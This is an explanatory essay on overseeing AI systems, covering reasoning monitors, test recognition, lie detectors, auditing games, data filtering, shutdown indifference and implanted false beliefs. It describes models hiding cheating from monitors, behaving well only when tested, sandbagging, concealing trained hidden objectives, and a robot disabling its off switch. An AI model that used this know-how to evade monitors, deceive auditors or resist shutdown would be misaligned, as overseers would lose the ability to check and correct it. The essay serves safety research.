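A person or a second AI can check a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of a harmful plan. This monitoring is useful only if the model can't easily make those steps look innocent.

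In 2026 OpenAI measured this inability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Its researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words connected with the problem, or end every sentence with a given word. They gave over 13,000 of these tasks to 13 reasoning models. The leading models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They had understood it, because they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then continued to do so.

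Different changes to a model moved the score in different directions:

| Change | Effect on control over written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Rises, but levels off at larger sizes |
| Longer reasoning | Falls |
| More reinforcement learning | Falls, by more than a factor of ten in one small model trained on mathematics |
| Telling the model that someone is monitoring it | Rises slightly |

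Developers have been increasing model size, reasoning length and reinforcement learning together, so these results don't show whether the score will rise or fall. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why control is so low or whether it will stay low. The weakness could therefore come from current training methods and disappear in a later model.

A low average may also hide a strength. A model could score 15% by following every kind of instruction 15% of the time, or by always following about one kind in seven and never following the rest. In the second case, a monitor could not catch a plan that the model could disguise using only those kinds. OpenAI acknowledges that models control some features of their reasoning better than others, and that following a user's instruction is only a proxy for hiding something on the model's own initiative.

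One encouraging finding is that prompts found by an automatic search for ways to increase control worked on the instructions used in the search but transferred poorly to new kinds. KataGo's defences against the ring attack had the same limitation, but in that case it hurt the defender.

A model that can't control its written reasoning can still escape this kind of monitoring if it doesn't need to write the reasoning down. The strongest models used to have to spell out a word to count its letters, but now they can often answer immediately. If a harmful action becomes easy enough for a model to plan without writing, there will be no written plan for the monitor to detect.

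### Recognising a test

Overseers also rely on models not recognizing when they are in a test rather than in ordinary use. A model with this recognition, called evaluation awareness, could behave well only when it expects somebody to check.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the overseer will measure a rate of 0.5%, and if it recognises 99%, the overseer will measure 0.01%. An overseer who knew the recognition rate could correct for it, but the correction becomes unreliable as that rate approaches 100%, because at 99% only ten of 1,000 tests would provide any information about ordinary behaviour.

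This gap is already partly closed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained linear probes on six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for all six models, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal activity therefore differs between tests and ordinary use, though this alone doesn't show that they act on the difference or would mention it.

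Larger models seem to be better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the strength of this internal signal follows a power law in four families of openly available models, so each doubling in size multiplies it by the same factor. The paper suggests using the law to forecast the awareness of future models. But the signal is measured by a score with a maximum, which can't follow a power law forever, so such forecasts are safer over one or two doublings than over ten.

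The clues that models use to recognize a test also change as models get larger. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), small models rely heavily on a few telltale words. An overseer can remove those words from a test. As models approach 12 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, they increasingly reason about the purpose of the prompt or recall the benchmark it came from. Rewording a test is much less likely to disguise it from a model that reasons about its purpose.

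Some larger models recognise quite specific tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was shown transcripts of tests of its alignment, it correctly identified them as alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that these reports use different measures, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

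Testing itself can help to close the gap. Google DeepMind published its stealth and awareness tests so that others could use them, and later models may learn from the published versions during training. Models gradually become able to recognise public tests, but keeping tests secret would prevent outside researchers from checking them.

### How training can remove the sign and leave the behaviour

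A developer who catches a model writing down a plan to cheat will be tempted to penalise such plans in training. The model can then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down.

A made-up example shows how the second can win. A model cheats on 10% of its training tasks. In nine cheats out of ten it writes down its plan, and a monitor reads the plan and cancels the reward. A cheat the monitor misses earns one point, while honest work earns 0.6 points on average because it sometimes fails. Suppose each round of training makes every behaviour more or less common in proportion to the points it earns.

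| Rounds of training | Cheating that the monitor sees | Actual cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 65% |

The penalty helps a great deal at first. After the first round, though, the only cheats left are ones the monitor can't detect, and they get more reward than honest work. From then on, the developer sees a perfect record whether or not the model cheats.

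A model with little control over its written reasoning would start with few hidden cheats, which would slow the spread of hidden cheating but not stop it. If only one task in a million started with a hidden cheat, hidden cheating would reach half of all tasks after about 27 rounds instead of nine, provided it occurred in training at all. Real training is more complicated, and a penalty might also teach a model to be honest in general. The example shows only that once developers have trained a model against a monitor, they can't tell from a clean record on that monitor whether the model is honest or hides its cheating.

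Using the monitor to reject finished models is less risky than training against it. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate models are safe, 15 misbehave visibly and five misbehave without any visible sign. Rejecting the 15 leaves five bad models among 85, or about 6%, and checking the remaining models again doesn't raise that share. But a team that adjusts its training after each rejection until some model passes is also training against the monitor, only more slowly.

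OpenAI says that it is committed to not applying such pressure directly to its leading models' written reasoning, and that this pressure could stop monitoring from working even if models still have little control over their reasoning. Google DeepMind's practice with Gemini 3 Pro was close to this. It penalised long reasoning to save computation, but with minor exceptions it calculated the other rewards without looking at the reasoning. It considers the remaining pressure insignificant, and found that 99.85% of transcripts appeared informative about the model's answer. That figure is reassuring about ordinary tasks, but it would hardly change if a model had learned to leave one rare kind of plan out of its reasoning.

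### When an overseer can rely on a gap

An overseer who relies on a gap in an AI's abilities has to keep measuring it on the whole deployed system, including its tools and stored notes. OpenAI treats a model's control over its written reasoning as an early warning sign and planned to report it for each new leading model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A rising score would prompt a search for other safeguards before the monitor that reads this reasoning stopped working.

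The margin should be larger than the largest improvement anyone has seen between two rounds of testing. If an overseer considers a model dangerous once it solves eight of the eleven awareness tests, and models have gained three between two rounds, then a score of five is already too high. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its buffer.

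Some tests and monitors should also stay out of training altogether, with nobody using their results to adjust the model. If the visible signs disappear on the monitor that developers trained against but persist on one they kept aside, they have evidence that the behaviour survived. This costs something, because the developers must leave a known fault uncorrected or find a way to correct it without using the signal that revealed it. (Lie detectors that read a model's internal activity lose their value in the same way if developers train against them.)

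Relying on several gaps in a model's abilities gives less protection than it seems to. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If the same improvement in the model defeats both, they fail together close to 10% of the time. The safeguards described here are linked in this way. Low stealth scores are weak evidence if the model recognises the test. For models with too much stealth and awareness, Google DeepMind's named safeguard is monitoring their written reasoning, but models that are good at avoiding suspicion are also the most likely to have learned to control what they write.

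## Detecting deception through the deceiver's gaps

A model that can keep a lie out of its written reasoning may still reveal it elsewhere. A bookkeeper who steals from a firm has a similar problem. Honest records agree because they describe the same events, but the thief has to make the ledger, the invoices and the bank records agree, and may forget a record that no auditor has ever asked for, such as the delivery driver's log.

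Several methods for catching deceptive AI look for such neglected places. Suppose a deceiver has covered 90% of the places where someone might check, and an overseer checks ten at random. The chance of finding at least one uncovered place is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the deceiver has covered 99%, the chance drops to about 10%. Overseers do better if they can guess which places the deceiver has neglected.

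### Lies and honest errors

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. When DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday for Adam Kalai, it probably lacked the real date, so it made an error. KataGo's forecasts of certain victory, just before it lost a ring of stones, were errors too. A perfect lie detector would flag neither, so it can't replace a search for blind spots. A fact-checker would find both claims false but couldn't tell whether they were errors or lies.

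Researchers usually find out what a model knows by asking it in a neutral setting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses this method on transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it judges correctly when asked neutrally.

A researcher who compares two settings in this way can mistake a blind spot for a lie. For example, if a model loses count sooner with section signs than with commas, using commas in the neutral question and section signs in the test would make honest miscounts look like lies. Ideally, the two settings would differ only in the reason to lie, but that reason adds text to the prompt, which can also confuse a model.

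### Unrelated questions after a lie

The simplest way to catch a liar is to ask. This didn't work on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?" Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, therefore asked about other things:

1. They took a conversation that ended with a suspected lie.
2. They added one of 48 fixed yes-or-no questions and recorded the model's answer.
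3. They reset the conversation and repeated this with each of the other questions.
4. They fed the 48 answers into a logistic regression, which gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the model had lied.

Half the questions were about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Ten were about plain facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 had no right answer, including a request to pick yes or no at random. The overseer doesn't need to know whether the suspected statement is true.

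Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the detector to lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then tested it on other kinds of lie without refitting it. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

| Kind of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lies on new subjects | above 0.99 |
| Lies about one chosen subject only | 0.98 |
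| Lies told to achieve a goal in a role-play, such as a sale | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The detector also worked on four versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to lie, with AUCs from 0.94 to 1.00. These models' prompts didn't tell them to lie, so the detector can't simply have been reacting to the wording of such an instruction.

To test how the detector handled honest errors, the researchers took truthful models and replaced their correct answers with wrong ones. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it wasn't just checking facts. However, its score rose and fell with the model's tendency to lie in *later* answers, so it seems to have measured a readiness to keep lying more than the lie itself. It raised false alarms about models that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the model had been told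 to be truthful from then on.

This explains much of the difference between the kinds of lie. A model instructed to lie about everything will often get the Venezuela question wrong too, but a model playing a salesperson who hides a dog breed's illnesses has no reason to. On lies told to achieve a goal, a detector that used only the factual questions had an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing. A detector that used only the questions with no right answer reached 0.62, or 0.81 when it used the model's probabilities of saying yes and no instead of its actual answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues couldn't explain why those questions work, so an overseer can't tell which changes to a model would stop them working.

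### Reading deception from internal activity

A model might answer every question well and still differ internally when it lies. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for such a difference with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. As *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the design, the probe is trained on factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and uses the model's internal activity to distinguish the two conditions. It scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's tokens. The threshold for raising an alarm is set so that only 1% of answers to ordinary requests exceed it.

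Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe judges each answer by the average score of its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers in a role-playing test. The published threshold must therefore have been too low, and more than 1% of ordinary answers would have exceeded it.

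A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for this. In one test, a model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the bracket instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that rates the second reply as more honest is detecting obedience to the instruction. A second test separated truth from how probable the model finds an answer, and a third separated it from what a character in the prompt believes. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

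These probes had learned shortcuts, much as Shah's networks learned to classify by the digit and ignore the photograph. In most of their training data, dishonest answers were probably also disobedient or improbable. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and added examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. The new probe passed all three tests, but it could still be relying on another shortcut that nobody has tested for.

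### The shortage of real deception

Measuring a deception detector's accuracy requires answers that are known to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such answers. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

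Some apparent deception may only be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, might be tricking its owner, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical would help to tell which. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her. A deception detector's results on that model might therefore reveal little about how well it would work on a model that plans to deceive.

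Role-play causes a different problem. One widely used test casts the model as a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House and gives it a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice in its reply, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write prompts from this collection of tests, it often named AI researchers, a sign that it can recognize such prompts as tests.

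Von Klinski and colleagues count false statements made in character as lies if they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They reason that users get the same false information either way. This definition makes sense for protecting users, but it doesn't help an overseer determine whether a model has a plan.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, one request to stop role-playing almost always got a model to drop characters like the secret agent. If the prompt convinced Gemini, its claim to be Qwen was an honest error.

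To build better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and looked for evidence that each one knew what it was hiding. One type of model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when the user asks directly. In its written reasoning, it states that it knows the user's gender and should deny knowing.

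The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

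Part of the drop comes from the threshold. On the trained models, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's design still had an AUC of 0.75, so it usually scored a lie above an honest answer. But the threshold that suited ordinary requests no longer separated lies from honest answers. To choose a better one, an overseer would need labelled lies from the same model, and normally wouldn't have any.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is inflated, because they kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden knowledge. This problem is hard to avoid. Researchers must confirm each lie in some other way before they can use it as a test case, so their tests leave out any lies that nobody can detect.

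Older test sets have worse problems with labels. Cooney and colleagues checked one part of Liars' Bench with an automated reviewer, which disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies. Smith and colleagues argue that no one can currently show that a detector works, and that an overseer would want such evidence before taking a costly step like withdrawing a model. They don't claim that detectors will fail on strategic deception.

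### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and one answer in a thousand is deceptive. In 100,000 answers, this gives:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true. In general, if a share *q* of answers is deceptive, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

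share of alarms that are true = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Catching every deceptive answer would hardly change the result, because 100 true alarms would still come with 999 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about 90% of alarms true. But to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, an overseer would have to test about 30,000 honest answers without a single alarm.

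The detector in the example is still useful for deciding what to review. A reviewer who checked the 1,094 flagged answers instead of all 100,000 would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, provided there was some other way to settle each case. Running the same detector again wouldn't help, because an honest answer that set it off by breaking an instruction would set it off again. If a second detector were equally good and its results were independent of the first's, about 90% of the answers that both flagged would be deceptive.

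An overseer might instead count alarms to decide whether a model ever deceives. With a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, an honest model would raise about 1,000 alarms in 100,000 answers, give or take 32, so 1,094 would look suspicious. But if the real rate were 1.1%, an honest model would raise about 1,100. Researchers can easily get this rate wrong, as the corrected threshold for Goldowsky-Dill's probe shows.

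### A search for a hidden objective

Auditors who examine a whole model can investigate their suspicions instead of relying on single alarms. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game. One group trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned from invented documents that reward models have biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate or answers that end by recommending a film. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. A user would see odd habits, and the auditors had to find the single aim behind them.

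Marks and colleagues thought the model might keep its secret mainly when writing as the assistant. A chat model reads a conversation as a text with two speakers, the user and the assistant, and its secrecy training covers what it writes as the assistant. An auditor can instead have it write the user's next message, or continue a third-person text about the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the original model revealed information about its biases in 1.2% of the messages it wrote as the user and in 11.4% of the third-person texts. Although these rates are low, an auditor who sampled 100 user messages would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one leak, and one who sampled 20 third-person texts would have about a 91% chance.

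The gap didn't appear in every model. Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, and both methods often revealed its objective at first. After they trained it further to keep the objective secret as the assistant, its leak rates in the other roles also fell to nearly zero, so secrecy can spread beyond the role in which a model learned it.

Other models do show the gap. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. For two of the three kinds, a smaller AI auditor could find the secret more than 90% of the time when the model was made to write as the user. None of their methods worked well on the third kind, whose secret was a single word.

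Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining findings from many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. The most important tools examined the model's internal activity and searched its training data, and an outside overseer may not have access to either. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the rates may be too optimistic.

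*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, allowing ten guesses per model. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied texts outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents about their behaviour, and the tool helped much less with models trained on examples of it. An auditor's success in such a game may therefore depend heavily on the training method, and nobody knows which method best resembles how a real hidden objective would arise.

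Auditors did worse in a second game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions. The auditors couldn't reliably identify which ones. The rules barred them from comparing the suspect models with one another, because the game was meant to imitate the situation of an evaluator who has only one untrusted model to examine.

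### Whether a deceiver must leave gaps

One argument that deception must leave traces is that lying takes extra work. Twenty claims form 190 pairs, and an overseer can check any pair for a contradiction. True claims can't contradict one another, but a liar has to keep the false ones consistent. This is hard for people, who have limited memory, but it may be much easier for a language model, which can answer question after question as a convinced flat-earther would.

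A stronger argument is that a deceiver must know the truth to act on it. The theorems about memory support this, because an agent that has to act differently in two circumstances must be able to tell them apart. But they don't show that the knowledge takes a form a probe can read, or that it is active whenever the model lies. Cywiński and colleagues found that their methods for reading internal activity worked less well when the auditor asked the model about its secret directly. The model could refuse to answer without using the secret.

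Smith and colleagues add that a detector can generalise only if different lies have something in common inside the model. Interrogators can sometimes catch human liars through signs of stress, although people can lie without feeling stressed, and a model might have no equivalent of stress. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, yet contain no part that represents this tactic, because its search finds each such move separately. Deception could likewise be a clear pattern in a model's behaviour without having a single internal cause.

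The evidence on whether more capable models hide their lies better is mixed. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four of their detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. If capability alone closed the gaps that detectors exploit, the detectors should have done worse. But these models had been told to lie, and none had been trained to hide it from a detector. Results on lies instilled by training suggest that how a model came to lie matters more for detection than its general ability.

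Most of the gaps that these methods use therefore seem incidental to deception. Lying doesn't require a model to answer nonsense questions differently afterwards, or to reveal an objective when it writes as the user, and a capable deceiver could probably avoid both. Only the gap in behaviour looks necessary, because a secret that serves some purpose must eventually change what the model does, as when the model that denied knowing its user's gender chose feminine endings in French. An overseer can set tasks in which using the secret would make a visible difference, but has to guess what kind of secret to look for. If a model would act on its secret only in one rare situation, the overseer may find nothing beforehand.

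## Creating blind spots on purpose

Designers can try to build blind spots into an AI, rather than leave overseers to work with whatever gaps they find in a deceptive one. A model that knows nothing about pathogens can't help anyone make a pathogen, and an agent that sees nothing to lose in being switched off has no motive to resist. Designers can leave knowledge out of an AI, make it disregard an event it knows about, or teach it something false.

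### AI that doesn't model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 online post, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked for more work on AI that has no model of human preferences or psychology, mainly because people could then trust their own checks more. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and experts review the plans. Only 20 of every 100 plans are good, and the experts approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 18 good plans and 8 bad ones, so an approved plan is good about 69% of the time. If the AI has learned what experts like, it may make its bad plans just as convincing as its good ones. The experts then approve 18 good plans and 72 bad ones, so an approved plan is good 20% of the time, the same as a plan nobody has reviewed.

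Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that keeping an AI ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem, because developers who keep adjusting a system until its plans pass review are also selecting for plans that fool reviewers, though more weakly. They also worry that a programming mistake, such as a sign error, could make an AI pursue the opposite of its goal, which would probably be worse if the goal referred to what people want than if it referred to solving puzzles.

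Most useful tasks involve people, so it is hard to keep information about people out of training. A transit system has passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to form a model of people than one trained on human text and video. Language models train on human text, so they acquire the model of people that the proposal would leave out. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists as one hope an AI that helps with safety research without understanding human psychology, but it also includes a guess that AIs without such limits will eventually be more powerful. If so, the plan would depend on developers accepting less powerful AIs.

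### Filtering a dangerous subject

Leaving out one subject is more practical. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, without biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents. A milder one sent those from the final stage to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

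The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure of ignorance, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

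The ignorance was also hard to reverse. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, which usually defeats safeguards developers add after the original training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, but the same training had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

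A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper before the question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied texts. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by giving trusted biologists a version connected to a database of the missing material, and everyone else a version without it.

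Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. They had reason to think that models can learn from short passages, since GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from sentences scattered through English documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology questions.

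The handicap grew with model size, which is encouraging because an overseer wants a blind spot that persists as models improve. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and larger models may be better at working out what is missing.

### What a model can infer from the remaining text

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave the evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between a place called "City 50337" and various real cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each distance confines the place to a circle on the globe, and three circles are normally enough to locate it. No single training example gave the answer, but the trained model could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and typical food without writing out any reasoning.

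It did so more often than chance, but not reliably. In another task, GPT-3.5 had to work out mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and it never learned some of them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them.

This is a problem for filtering, though the experiment makes the inference easier than it would usually be. The model had about 5,000 examples pointing to each hidden city. It had also already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to attach a new name to that information. A filter that removes a whole subject also removes much of this background. The text left after filtering in the medical and biological experiments must have contained hints, and the models still did badly. A narrow filter that deletes one fact and leaves the surrounding science intact is much more vulnerable to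 this kind of inference.

Facts about the model itself may be the hardest to withhold, because its own behaviour is evidence of them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained only to choose the riskier of two options, yet could report that they were risky when asked about themselves.

### Making an agent disregard an event

An agent can also know about an event and give it no weight. Stuart Armstrong, who worried in a 2015 post about AI with unfamiliar biases, also worked on creating a useful one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the idea with a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people it thinks are 18 or over, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Staff check the age of only 1% of visitors. If the robot made a mistake,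 they correct it and deduct a point. Checks are so rare that the robot's best plan is to give everybody a wristband and sell more drinks.

The designer can change this by paying the robot a fixed amount *c* whenever nobody checks, whatever it did. Its expected reward is then

P(no check) × *c* + P(check) × (average usual reward when somebody checks).

The robot can't influence how often staff check, so it can only improve the last factor. In the example, two out of three people who look too young are too young. If staff check, giving such a person a wristband earns ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 1 = −⅓ of a point on average, and withholding it earns zero, so the robot withholds it. It behaves as if staff always check, although it knows they check only once in a hundred visits. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief.

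The method requires an event whose probability the agent can't change. A robot could usually change the probability of its own shutdown, for example by hiding its off switch or persuading people not to use it. For such cases, designers can add a compensating reward.

Suppose a robot values finishing its work at 10 and an early shutdown at 2, and its operators will press the button with a probability of 0.5. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it disables the button at a cost of 1, it gets 9, so it disables it. Now let the robot receive an extra payment when it shuts down, equal to

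(value it expected from continuing) − (value it gets after shutdown) = 10 − 2 = 8.

Shutdown is now worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as finishing, so the robot has no reason to prevent or provoke the press.

### Why an indifferent agent neglects its off switch

The same calculation shows what is wrong with the method.

| What the robot does | Value without the payment | Value with the payment |
|---|---|---|
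| Leaves a working button alone | 6 | 10 |
| Disables the button, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Takes a shortcut worth 0.5 that happens to cut the button's cable | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Repairs a broken button, at a cost of 0.1 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Leaves a broken button broken | 10 | 10 |

With the compensating reward, the robot no longer has a reason to disable the button for its own sake. But it will still cut the cable if doing so earns it half a point, and it won't make a repair if it would lose a tenth of a point. Because the robot loses nothing when someone presses the button, it has no reason to care whether the button works.

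Nate Soares and colleagues had asked for more than this in 2015, when they described a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists some of their conditions. The agent should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, but indifference provides neither. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that a simple version of the payment can leave an agent with a reason to take a route that avoids the button, and doesn't make it build the button into agents it creates.

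The compensating reward is also fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete it without changing its expected reward. They suggest making it slightly too large, for instance by subtracting only 99% of the value after shutdown. In the example, it becomes 10 − 0.99 × 2 = 8.02. The robot would then lose a little by deleting it, but would also slightly prefer that somebody press the button.

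Later proposals try to fill the gap. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to convert any goal into one that accepts shutdown, and extends it to new agents that the first agent creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's goals in strict order and puts keeping the switch usable above the ordinary task. A robot with this ranking would refuse the shortcut however much reward it offered, but only because it cares about the switch, so this fix removes the blind spot. All these results also assume that the designer can write down a reward and that the agent maximises it. A language model has no line of code that sets the value of being shut down, so a developer would have to train indifference into it and hope that the indifference generalises.

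### Implanting false beliefs

Developers know how to change what a language model treats as true. They might want a model to think that a monitored server is unmonitored, so that if it misbehaves, it does so where somebody is watching. Researchers usually say that a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true, which leaves open whether it has beliefs in the human sense.

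In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They used 24 false claims, some plausible, such as a golfer having turned down a rival tour, and some absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the claim was true, which cost about $80. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

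The models repeated the false claims and also mostly applied them in related tasks, unless the claims were absurd. For example, after reading that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance.

The beliefs also held up under questioning. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, belief fell only slightly. When a second AI spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the models often argued back with supporting details from the invented documents. Models that had received the claim only in a prompt tended to give it up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up these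 beliefs more easily when challenged than models gave up beliefs implanted one at a time.

More reasoning didn't do much to weaken the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think critically for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. None of their four ways of extending its reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs, and it changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript it recalled that 350°F is the common advice, then settled on 450°F anyway. Past 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself, so the test is weak evidence about current models that can reason usefully for much longer. The researchers also suggest that models haven't been trained to question their beliefs, and that future ones might be.

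Training was less effective at instilling absurd claims. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability that a model assigned to the false answer before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well training instilled different claims.

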